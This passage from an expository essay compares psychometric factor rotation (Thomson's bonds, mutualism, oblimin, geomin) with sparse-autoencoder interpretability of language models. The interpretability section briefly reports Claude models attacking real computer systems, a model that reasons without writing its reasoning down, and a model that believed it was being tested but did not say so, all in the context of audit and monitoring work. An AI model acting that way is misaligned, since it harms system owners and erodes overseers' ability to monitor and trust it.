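Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one and seemed to combine them. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one.

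The sparsity penalty rewards the larger SAE for this. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and each has the value 1, two separate latents incur a penalty of 2. A single "blue square" latent along the diagonal gives an equally good reconstruction with a value of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. The penalty does favour particular axes, as realists want, but in a large enough dictionary those axes can be the compounds rather than their parts.

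Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the dictionary of the first. The meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct each of the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four at a time. It broke down a latent that responds to Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

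Two checks suggest that such decompositions are more than lucky examples. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of the active meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, while guessing would give 20%, but the four wrong options were random latents and so probably easy to rule out. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of SAEs of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the closest directions from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made reconstruction only slightly worse.

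Even so, the meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the latent directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something specific to Einstein that German scientists in general don't share. The number of meta-latents is also a choice, so there is no more reason to call the parts atomic than the whole. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective, but say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their experiments show that standard SAEs do not find such units, but not whether another method could.

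Potts (2026) is more doubtful. In *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes to a comic rap about interpretability, he argues that even perfect reconstruction at a fixed level of sparsity does not determine an SAE's features, and that the conditions that would determine them are unlikely to hold in practice. For instance, one latent with the value 1 incurs the same penalty as two latents with the same direction and the value 0.5 each. A method that limits the number of active latents would favor the single latent, but it would also favor one "blue square" latent over separate latents for "blue" and "square".

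### Judging a decomposition by its uses

If no dictionary is the correct one, a researcher can still choose the best one for a particular task, such as detecting a concept or removing it from the network. Leask and colleagues recommend doing this by trying several dictionary sizes.

Some of the largest interpretability teams have since moved towards judging all their work by its uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind team's shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems whose solution would make advanced AI safer. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. It advises starting with the simplest methods, including prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. Under this approach, an SAE has to outperform simpler methods, no matter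 how natural its latents look.

Anthropic's team, which had found the DNA and Golden Gate Bridge latents, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction.

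Lindsey's reasons for the team's priorities are mostly practical. The team needs to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened, such as Claude models' attacks on real computer systems. It also worries that reading a model's written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. A full account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult to produce. These reasons don't imply that the components are a matter of convention, since a realist who thought it would take twenty years to find the true features could set the same priorities.

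One of Anthropic's newer tools doesn't use a fixed list of components. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in prose and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Together, the two copies form an autoencoder whose code is text. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated these findings with other methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines.

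The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging interpretability research by its results crowds out work aimed at understanding. It argues that interpretability methods have extra overhead and compete with methods that never look inside the network, so research survives if it scores well, whether or not it explains anything. It adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the describing model's output can be fabricated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that their training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, which is why they need the independent checks.

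### When equal fit is not enough

The case for conventionalism is strongest for two rotations of the same factor model. Both imply the same correlations, so they make the same predictions about any new sample from the same population that takes the same tests. They can also describe the same interventions. If a reading course raises scores on the two verbal tests by 0.8 and on the two arithmetic tests by 0.2, the first pair of axes describes this as a rise of 1 in verbal ability with no change in arithmetical ability, and the second describes it as a rise of 0.71 in both general ability and the leaning towards words.

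A single course does not decide between the two descriptions. But if many courses each changed one ability and left the other unchanged, the first description would need one number for each course's effect, while the second would need two, always in the same ratio apart from its sign. The second description would still be possible, but it would not explain the pattern. Whether such a pattern exists depends on teaching and minds, not on the choice of axes.

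Two SAEs that fit one collection of text equally well can also differ in how well they fit another. In the earlier example of legal French, a single latent could replace separate latents for "legal" and "French". On a French cookbook, the separate latents can still represent the text, but the combined latent either doesn't activate or adds legal content to the reconstruction.

Leask and colleagues also found that a dictionary's size affects how useful it is. On eight datasets, they tried to detect known properties, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review, from the single most useful latent. The best dictionary size depended on the dataset. In another test, they deleted the latents most relevant to one concept and checked whether a classifier for that concept lost accuracy while classifiers for other concepts kept theirs. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations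 more accurately but tended to score lower on this test, though the decline was not steady. A researcher who chose a dictionary only for its reconstruction accuracy could therefore end up with one that separates concepts poorly.

A realist can also answer without using SAEs. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are its natural units and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He retrained versions of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, with later architectural improvements. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the improved network. When he varied the network's size over a 300-fold range, smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

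If Cammarata is right, the network determines how finely it divides the world, and the analyst can read off the division instead of choosing it. This would not settle what the units are in the layer Leask and colleagues studied. That layer belongs to the residual stream, the running vector that a language model passes from layer to layer, which has no neurons of this kind. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, but he notes that the figure still depends on what the analyst counts as one thing.

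## The case that correlations need no hidden common cause

Several thermometers in a room agree because the room's temperature drives them all. An economic index only summarises the fortunes of many companies, so a rise in the index does not make any of them richer. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) use this contrast in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* to ask what kind of thing a psychological factor is. For a century, some psychologists have argued that factors are like the index. They accept that the correlations are real but attribute them to many overlapping or interacting causes, none of which corresponds to the factor. Unlike conventionalists, they think there is a fact about what produces the correlations, and that factor analysis can miss it.

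### Thomson's bonds

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson began making this case in 1916, with experiments using dice. Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, traces how the experiments grew into a model of "bonds", which Thomson defined only as very simple aspects of whatever causes test performance. In its simplest form the model works as follows:

1. A mind contains N bonds. Their strengths vary from person to person, independently of one another, and each has variance 1.
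2. Test i uses each bond with probability pᵢ, so it uses about pᵢN of them. The draw is random, but the test then uses the same bonds in everyone. Thomson called pᵢ the richness of the test.
3. A person's score is the sum of the strengths of the bonds that the test uses, so the scores have a variance of about pᵢN.
4. Tests i and j have about pᵢpⱼN bonds in common. This number is also their covariance, because the remaining bonds are independent.

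Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

rᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN · pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, and two tests have richnesses of 0.81 and 0.64. They use about 8,100 and 6,400 bonds and share about 5,184, so they correlate at 5,184/7,200, or 0.72. Adding two more tests, with richnesses of 0.49 and 0.36, gives this table:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
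|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (p = 0.81) | – | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test 2 (p = 0.64) | 0.72 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test 3 (p = 0.49) | 0.63 | 0.56 | – | 0.42 |
| Test 4 (p = 0.36) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – |

A single general factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would produce the same table, since each loading is the square root of a richness. The table also passes Spearman's check for a general factor, which requires differences such as 0.63 × 0.48 − 0.54 × 0.56 to be zero. Thomson could have explained Spearman's own results with bonds too. Loadings of 0.96 for Classics and 0.65 for music would mean that Classics used about 92% of a boy's bonds and music about 42%.

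Thomson first presented his bonds model as a possible alternative to Spearman's model, but later argued that it was the more likely explanation and called the causes behind factors "an inextricable tangle". *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived it. The follow-up paper, *Measuring mental capacity*, describes Thomson's and Spearman's models as statistically indistinguishable, though they imply very different pictures of the brain.

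### Abilities that help each other grow

In Thomson's model, tests correlate because they use the same bonds. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed a different mechanism, mutualism, which they borrowed from ecology. The species in a lake affect one another, so a lake that does well on one measure of water quality or wildlife tends to do well on others. If some lakes did better than others on every measure, a biologist would not need to suppose that each lake had a certain amount of general lake quality.

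Mental abilities may support one another in a similar way. A better memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make memory more efficient. Van der Maas and colleagues describe the growth of ability i in one person by the equation

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the level at which it would stop growing without help. The weight Mᵢⱼ measures how much ability j helps ability i, and is the same for everyone. The first term on its own gives an S-shaped growth curve that levels off at Kᵢ. The second term adds the help. Growth stops when

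xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

With only two abilities and both weights at 0.2, the first ability's final level is (K₁ + 0.2K₂)/0.96. Each final level therefore depends on both limits. If K₁ and K₂ are independent and have equal variance, the final levels correlate at 0.38.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the abilities had independent limits and did not help each other, their correlations were close to zero. They then made the limits correlate at about 0.5, as they would under a theory of general intelligence, still without any help between abilities. The abilities also correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well. They then made the limits independent again and let each ability help every other with a weight of 0.05. The correlations were again close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted again, with high loadings for every ability.

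Such small weights are enough because each ability receives help from fifteen others, and the help compounds. On average, the abilities grew to about four times the level they would have reached alone. They would have grown without limit if the weights had been equal and above 1/15. The result also held when the researchers drew the weights at random, with about 5% of them negative. When they set the weights to 0.08 within groups of four abilities and 0.02 between groups, they got four correlated factors, a pattern that psychologists usually describe with a general factor above narrower ones.

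People in the simulation still differ in overall ability, because some have higher limits on average than others. But one person may do well because of high limits on memory, another because of high limits on language, and a third because none of their limits is low. No single biological quantity lies behind all their scores.

### Different mechanisms with the same distribution

If every ability helps every other equally, and the limits vary equally, mutualism implies exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings. For the 16 abilities in the simulation, each loading would be about 0.71. Other mutualism models have no equivalent factor model. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example of one in which the helping relations form a circle.

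For right-or-wrong answers, Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, show that the equivalence is broader. They begin with the Curie–Weiss model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let xᵢ be +1 if a person answers question i correctly and −1 otherwise, let δᵢ be the easiness of the question, and let s be the sum of all the xᵢ. The probability of a set of answers is

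p(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ δᵢxᵢ + s²/2)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Expanding s² gives a product xᵢxⱼ for every pair of questions, so the answers pull one another into agreement. There is no hidden variable in the formula.

The mathematician Mark Kac found a way to put one in. If θ is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of exp(sθ) is exactly exp(s²/2). Replacing exp(s²/2) with this average leaves every probability unchanged, but the expression inside the average is now

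exp(Σᵢ xᵢ(δᵢ + θ))

This is a product of one term per question, so the answers are independent for any given θ. It has the form of the Rasch model, a standard model of test answers in which θ is a person's ability. A psychologist could fit that model to these data and estimate everyone's ability, even if the answers had actually influenced one another directly.

Selection can also produce the same distribution. Suppose the answers are independent, but a set of answers is more likely to reach the researcher when s² is large. Sets in which most answers agree are then over-represented, which creates correlations that did not exist in the whole population.

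In the Curie–Weiss model, every pair of questions has the same influence on each other, while the Ising model allows the strength to differ between pairs. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, 2016) describes how the Ising model is equivalent to models with several hidden abilities. Psychologists now use such networks as an alternative to factor models.

The equivalence also limits the case for mutualism. *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026) points out that network models can recover meaningful structure even when a common cause generated the data. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) found that a network model fitted scores from a widely used adult intelligence test better than a general-factor model did. That result describes the pattern of correlations, but it doesn't show that the abilities influence one another. In *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*,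 Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026) likewise advise researchers to keep statistical models separate from theories of the mind.

### The defence of g and the evidence

Tredoux argues that Thomson's model divides g into parts instead of eliminating it, because a bond that can add points on any test is already a small piece of general ability. The algebra partly supports him. The sum of all N bonds correlates with test i at √pᵢ, and holding this sum constant removes the correlations between tests, so the sum behaves statistically just as g should. But two people can have the same sum from different bonds, which would make the sum an index of many causes.

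Tredoux also objects that chance alone does not create the pattern, because Thomson had to assume a richness for each test, and that Thomson never explained how a mind would divide a problem among its bonds. The second objection applies to g as well. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that researchers still don't agree on what g is or how it produces test scores.

Some objections are empirical. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck argued that the bonds model does not easily explain three findings. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they should use few bonds. Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas the model predicts general impairment. In 2017 van der Maas and colleagues questioned whether these findings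 were robust.

More detailed statistics can rule out some models. A partial correlation is the correlation between two tests after controlling for all the others. If one factor with positive loadings explains a set of tests, every partial correlation is above zero. In a sparse network, where most pairs have no direct link, most partial correlations are zero. Van Bork, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Variable Models and Networks*, propose a test based on differences of this kind. The test could not distinguish a one-factor model from the simulated network of 16 equally helpful abilities, because both produce identical covariances.

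*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking at the geometry of scores instead. With one factor and many tests, people's expected scores should lie along a line, whereas scores that depend on thousands of bonds could fill the whole space. But Spearman's model also gives each test its own specific factor. If these specific abilities are stable, expected scores would fill the space under that model too.

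Following people over time is more informative. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than either a g model or a model in which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, replicated the result in 227 children aged 6 to 8.

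These studies support mutualism, but they are observational, so another factor, such as schooling, could have helped the stronger students in both areas. The evidence is also mixed. Ren and colleagues (2026) reported that associative learning and reasoning reinforced each other in 160 Chinese schoolchildren, but the reanalysis *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* disputes this.

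Training one ability and measuring the others would test mutualism more directly. Weak transfer would not rule mutualism out, because in the 16-ability model, raising one ability by 1 point would raise each of the others by only about 0.17, even though the abilities correlate at about 0.5.

### Clusters that a network does not use

The same problem arises with neural networks, because some of the patterns in their activations come from the input. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, illustrates this with an imaginary network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers summarise the request in fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty use these numbers to draw the animal. Whether the animal is a giraffe affects the later layers only through the fifty numbers.

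Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on the later layers, using requests for hundreds of different animals. Bushnaq expects it to learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant" and, with a larger dictionary, "fat giraffe" as well. As with the "blue square" latent, the sparsity penalty is lower for a compound latent than for separate ones. If a giraffe has the value 1 on all fifty attributes, separate latents give a penalty of 50, while a single "giraffe" latent gives √50, or about 7.1.

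The "giraffe" latent describes the data well, because the same fifty values recur whenever someone asks for a giraffe, but it is a poor guide to how the network draws. If a researcher set the fifty numbers to suitable values for a unicorn, the later layers would draw one, even if the training data contained no unicorns. This would be unexpected if the network worked from a list of stored animals.

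Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model does a huge number of different tasks, but only a few on any given text. The fifty attributes would be sparse because they would be inactive whenever the network was not drawing animals. A dictionary of limited size also has to cover every other task, and using fifty latents for attributes instead of a thousand for animals leaves more latents for those tasks.

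A later essay from Apollo Research, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, gives a fuller version of the argument. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in a layer, from features of the model, which the network uses in its computation. In one example, a network receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve. The network's computation doesn't use this relationship, but anyone who analysed its activations would find the curve and might think it important.

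In another example, ten neurons respond to a number x, and the next layer approximates x² by adding up their outputs with fixed weights. These weights define the only direction in the ten-dimensional activation space that affects the next layer's output. An SAE would probably miss this direction because the activations alone do not identify it. One reader who tried the example pointed out that it can be found from the gradients, which measure how the output changes with each activation.

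The essay recommends methods that use this kind of information from outside the layer, such as gradients, weights or the activations of other layers. Transcoders, for instance, learn to predict a layer's output from its input. They are not a complete solution, because if a layer only rotated the curve of x and y, a transcoder could still divide the curve into segments that the network never uses.

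Several readers thought the essay too pessimistic. One argued that it is useful to know that a network represents "red" and "square", even if an SAE combines them into "red square". The reply was that the raw neurons also contain this information, and the purpose of a decomposition is to find the units the network computes with. Another defence is that a network predicts text better by learning the patterns in it, so most clusters in the activations should match something the network has learned. This is plausible for common patterns, but no network has the capacity to learn every pattern.

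The essay also acknowledges that SAE training does not always favor compound latents. When three features from one group are active together with three from another, separate latents require six active units, while one latent per pair requires nine. Even then, the network may not use the sparser set.

If dictionaries mainly reflect the data, changing the training text should change the latents even when the network stays the same. The essay reports that SAE latents do depend heavily on the training text. Realists can accept some of this, since an SAE cannot learn a feature that never appears in its data. They would have more trouble explaining why two SAEs divided up the same passages differently because the rest of their training text differed. The data-driven view also predicts that SAEs will find some readable latents in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

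The two views also differ about what happens in the next layer. If "giraffe" is one of the network's units, its effect there should be simple to describe. If the units are attributes, the effect of the "giraffe" latent will break down into fifty separate effects, most of which other animals share. Changing only the tail length should then change the tail in a drawing of any animal.

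## Correlated or uncorrelated factors: the dispute over rotation

Anyone who fits a model with several factors has to decide whether to let them correlate. In Thurstone's box problem the true factors did correlate, because long boxes also tended to be wide and tall. With mental tests, nobody knows whether the true factors correlate, and the estimated correlation between two factors depends partly on how the analyst rotates them.

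### What oblique rotation changes

An orthogonal rotation keeps all the factor correlations in Φ at zero. A model with m factors has m(m − 1)/2 of these correlations, so setting them to zero provides half of the m² − m restrictions needed to fix the axes. Oblique rotation lets the factors correlate, so all the restrictions must come from the loadings. But as Browne notes, it can generally produce a simpler table of loadings, because the axes can take more positions.

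The cost is that each variable now has two numbers per factor. Its loading in Λ is a weight, the amount by which the variable rises when that factor rises by one unit and the other factors stay the same. Its correlation with the factor is a different number, because a variable can correlate with a factor that has no direct effect on it. To find these correlations, multiply x = Λξ + ε by ξᵀ and average over people. The unique factors are independent of the common ones, so their term vanishes, leaving

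E[xξᵀ] = ΛΦ

Psychologists call Λ the pattern matrix and ΛΦ the structure matrix. If the factors are uncorrelated, Φ is the identity matrix and the two are the same. Conversely, if ΛΦ = Λ, then Λ(Φ − I) = 0, so Φ = I unless one column of Λ is a weighted sum of the others, in which case the model has more factors than it needs. "Loading" is therefore unambiguous in an orthogonal solution, but in an oblique one the reader has to check which matrix the analyst reported.

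### Two descriptions of six tests

Suppose three verbal tests load 0.8 on a verbal factor, three arithmetic tests load 0.8 on an arithmetic factor, all other loadings are zero, and the two factors correlate at 0.6. Two tests from the same group then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and two tests from different groups correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384.

Uncorrelated factors can reproduce the same correlations. Let each test load a on its own group's factor and b on the other. The correlations require

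a² + b² = 0.64 and 2ab = 0.384

Adding and subtracting these equations gives (a + b)² = 1.024 and (a − b)² = 0.256, so a is about 0.759 and b about 0.253. Varimax finds the same solution. Each pair in the table gives the number for the verbal factor first and the arithmetical factor second.

| | Correlated factors: pattern | Correlated factors: structure | Uncorrelated factors: both |
|---|---|---|---|
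| Each verbal test | 0.8, 0 | 0.8, 0.48 | 0.759, 0.253 |
| Each arithmetic test | 0, 0.8 | 0.48, 0.8 | 0.253, 0.759 |

The two models give the same fifteen correlations, and in both the unique factor accounts for 36% of each test's variance. The factors are also similar. If we draw them as arrows, with the cosine of the angle between two arrows equal to the factors' correlation, the correlated factors are 53 degrees apart. Turning each arrow outwards by about 18 degrees puts them at right angles. The original and rotated verbal factors correlate at 0.95, so most analysts would give them the same name.

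Which description is simpler depends on the standard used. Lecture slides on Revelle's teaching website, the Personality Project, introduce simple structure as "Simple in the eye of the beholder" before listing standards such as the fewest paths and the most zero loadings. By those standards the correlated factors are simpler, because they need six nonzero loadings and one factor correlation, while the uncorrelated factors need twelve nonzero loadings. Someone who wants to describe people by non-overlapping quantities would find the uncorrelated factors simpler. If we count distinct nonzero values, both descriptions need the same number, with 0.8 and 0.6 for the correlated factors and 0.759 and 0.253 for the uncorrelated ones.

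A better standard is how much each model rules out. If an analyst commits to the zeros before seeing the data and leaves the other loadings free, the correlated model has seven numbers to estimate from fifteen correlations, which leaves eight restrictions that the data could violate. The uncorrelated model has twelve loadings, one of which is set to fix the rotation, so eleven are estimated and only four restrictions remain. Unlike the uncorrelated model, the correlated model predicts, for instance, that r₁₄r₂₅ will equal r₁₅r₂₄ if tests 1 and 2 are verbal and tests 4 and 5 arithmetical. This advantage disappears if the analyst found the zeros by rotating the same data, because the zeros were then not predictions.

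Small loadings also matter in the uncorrelated solution, though they are often overlooked. The whole correlation of 0.384 between the verbal and arithmetical tests comes from products of 0.759 and 0.253. Calling the two factors purely verbal and purely arithmetical treats the 0.253 loadings as zero, which would imply that the two groups of tests are unrelated.

### Thurstone and Cattell against Guilford

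Thurstone thought there was no reason for the basic abilities to be uncorrelated, any more than the dimensions of a box. But in *Second-Order Factors* (1944) he warned against reading too much into correlations between abilities. They might reflect only how a researcher had selected the subjects, in which case they would have no more theoretical importance than the selection. He thought researchers had to look for a cause only if the same simple pattern kept appearing in groups selected in different ways.

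Selection is also an argument for oblique factors. Suppose that verbal and arithmetical ability are uncorrelated and Gaussian in the population, with equal variance, and that a school admits only children whose combined ability is above average. Among its pupils the abilities correlate at about −0.47, because a child who is weak in one has to be strong in the other to get in. The equation x = Λξ + ε still holds for every pupil, with the same Λ, so a test that didn't depend on verbal ability still doesn't. An oblique solution can keep all the zero loadings and let Φ change, but an orthogonal solution has to change the loadings even though the tests are the same. The choice of text affects the correlations between SAE latents in a similar way.

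Thurstone accepted that the choice of axes was open to dispute, even for boxes. He pointed out that one could describe a box by its volume and two ratios, length to width and length to height, instead of its three dimensions. These quantities would also be correlated. He considered a choice of axes valid only if it suggested a fruitful scientific interpretation. Otherwise the analyst might as well keep the orthogonal factors the calculation first produced, "or, better still," not do the analysis.

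Raymond Cattell, who developed influential theories of intelligence and personality, also favoured oblique factors. One objection to them is that they allow so much freedom that an analyst could find some tidy position in any data. In *The Uniqueness and Significance of Simple Structure*, Cattell and Gorsuch (1963) compared measurements of balls, which had a known structure, with two relatively random artificial datasets. Oblique simple structure was more uniquely determined in the ball data, as it should be if the method detects real structure.

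J. P. Guilford was the best-known defender of orthogonal factors. His "structure of intellect" model crossed five kinds of mental operation with four kinds of content and six kinds of product, giving 120 separate abilities. Uncorrelated factors suit such a scheme because each one describes something that the others leave out. They are also easier to work with because their contributions to a test's variance add up. In the orthogonal solution for the six tests, 0.759² + 0.253² = 0.64, so the verbal factor explains about 58% of the variance of a verbal test and the arithmetical factor about 6%. If a test loads on two correlated factors, its explained variance also includes a shared term, 2λ₁λ₂φ, which nobody can divide between them without a further convention. With orthogonal factors, the analyst also has no factor correlations to estimate. Those correlations may change from one sample to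 the next, though the school example suggests that the instability may move into the loadings instead.

All rotations fit equally well, so comparing them cannot settle the dispute, but fixing some loadings at zero beforehand can settle part of it. With such zeros and uncorrelated factors, the model for the six tests predicts a correlation of 0 between the groups, and the observed 0.384 refutes it. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) describes a comparison of this kind on seven datasets from Guilford's own research. Models with uncorrelated factors did not fit. When the factors could correlate, Guilford's model fitted better than the alternative. The results therefore supported his classification of the tests more than his assumption that the abilities were unrelated.

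Methodologists now generally recommend oblique rotation, and Browne considers it more appropriate in most practical situations. One reason to start with it is that uncorrelated factors are a special case of correlated ones, so if the true factors are nearly uncorrelated, a good oblique solution will be nearly orthogonal. Researchers have been slower to adopt oblique rotation, and varimax still predominated in leading psychology journals when Browne wrote in 2001.

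Some AI research also follows the older convention. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied factor analysis to the scores of 60 language models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, which they labelled as skills such as "long-document comprehension" and "social and ethical judgment". They adopted uncorrelated factors as a convention and noted that the loadings are identifiable only up to rotation. The analysis therefore cannot show whether a model that is better at one skill tends to be better at another, because any such tendency would have been absorbed into the loadings.

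### Promax, oblimin and geomin

Thurstone's followers rotated factors by hand, which could take weeks. They simplified the pattern matrix indirectly, by simplifying the correlations between the tests and a set of auxiliary "reference" factors, each uncorrelated with all but one of the real factors. Each column of these correlations is a multiple of the corresponding column of the pattern matrix, so zeros appear in the same places. But when programmers automated the procedure, the factors often collapsed, with the correlations between them drifting towards 1.

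Promax, which Hendrickson and White proposed in 1964, avoids the problem by starting from an orthogonal solution:

1. Rotate the factors with varimax.
2. Raise the size of each loading to a power, often 4, and keep its sign. This shrinks small loadings much more than large ones.
3. Treat the result as a target, and find the oblique transformation of the varimax loadings that comes closest to it.
4. Rescale the factors to have variance 1.

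In the six-test example, the larger varimax loading is exactly three times the smaller. Raising both to the fourth power makes the ratio 81 to 1, so the target has near-zeros where the correlated solution has zeros.

Jennrich and Sampson (1966), in *Rotation for Simple Loadings*, removed the need for reference factors by minimising a criterion on the pattern matrix itself. For n tests, the direct oblimin criterion is

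Σⱼ﹤ₖ [ Σᵢ λᵢⱼ²λᵢₖ² − (γ/n) (Σᵢ λᵢⱼ²)(Σᵢ λᵢₖ²) ]

where the outer sum runs over pairs of factors, i runs over tests, and γ is a constant that the analyst chooses. With γ = 0 only the first term remains, and the method is called direct quartimin. This term is zero when no test loads on more than one factor. Jennrich and Sampson proved that it goes to infinity as the factors become linearly dependent, so direct quartimin cannot collapse.

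Geomin, which Yates proposed in 1987, is more tolerant of tests that draw on several abilities. In Browne's slightly modified form it minimises

Σᵢ [ Πⱼ (λᵢⱼ² + ε) ]^(1/m)

where ε is a small constant such as 0.01. If ε were 0, a single zero loading would make a test's whole contribution zero. In a three-factor model, a test with loadings of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would then cost nothing, whereas quartimin would charge it 0.0625. But the criterion would also be indifferent to the test's other two loadings, and the small constant reduces this ambiguity.

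Applied to the exact correlations of the six tests, the methods give the following results.

| Method | Setting | Loading on own factor | Loading on other factor | Factor correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varimax | none | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Promax | power 2 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Promax | power 4 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Direct oblimin | γ = −1 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Direct oblimin | γ = 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
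| Direct oblimin | γ = 0.5 | 0.99 | −0.25 | 0.83 |
| Geomin | ε = 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Every row reproduces the fifteen correlations exactly. Changing γ from −1 to 0.5 nearly doubles the reported correlation between verbal and arithmetical ability, from 0.43 to 0.83. At γ = 1 there is no solution, because the criterion keeps falling as the factor correlation approaches 1. A statement that two abilities "correlate at 0.6" is therefore incomplete without the rotation and its settings.

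There is some reason to prefer γ = 0. When a pattern exists in which each test loads on only one factor, direct quartimin (γ = 0) finds it, and other values of γ can miss it. Jennrich and Sampson showed the same for the older, indirect form of oblimin with a three-variable example, in which γ = 0 found the perfect solution and the higher values they tried did not. Real tests seldom have a perfect pattern, though, so there is usually no known answer to check the choice of γ against.

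Smaller differences of this kind also appear in real data. Jennrich and Sampson compared direct quartimin with biquartimin, an indirect method with γ = 0.5, on scores from 24 psychological tests. In the indirect form, a higher γ tends to lower the factor correlations instead of raising them. The loadings from the two methods differed by only 0.016 on average and never by more than 0.071. The six factor correlations averaged 0.38 under direct quartimin and 0.32 under biquartimin, and the pair that differed most was 0.43 and 0.34. For Thurstone's twenty boxes, the factor correlations were 0.33, 0.34 and 0.25 under one method and 0.24, 0.25 and 0.20 under the other. An analyst would have given the factors the same names under either method but reported different correlations between them.

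Browne rotated the same 24 tests from twenty random starting positions. Most oblique criteria, including geomin, each produced a single solution, and these solutions were similar. One criterion, minimum entropy, which its inventor had intended only for orthogonal rotation, produced two pairs of factors with correlations of 1. Trying several criteria and starting positions is an easy way to find out how much a result depends on the method.

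### Rotation by Lᵖ losses

A newer family of criteria comes closer to counting zeros. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using $L^p$ Losses and Related Inference Problems*, rotate the factors to minimise

Q(Λ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ |λᵢⱼ|ᵖ

where p is an exponent between 0 and 1, with 1 included. When p is 1, Q is the sum of the absolute loadings. As p approaches 0, it approaches the number of nonzero loadings. For the six tests with p = 1, Q is 4.8 for the correlated factors and about 6.07 for the uncorrelated ones.

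Liu and colleagues prove that if the true pattern has at most one nonzero loading per test, and its columns are linearly independent, then no other oblique rotation has as low a value of Q, except those that only reorder the factors or flip their signs. The proof does not require the factors to be uncorrelated or non-Gaussian. It therefore answers the objection that recovery theorems such as Rohe and Zeng's depend on independence, but it assumes sparse loadings instead. The theorem does not transfer directly to SAEs, which have sparse codes instead of sparse loadings.

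If some tests load on several factors, the exponent starts to matter. Liu and colleagues give an example with seven variables and two uncorrelated factors:

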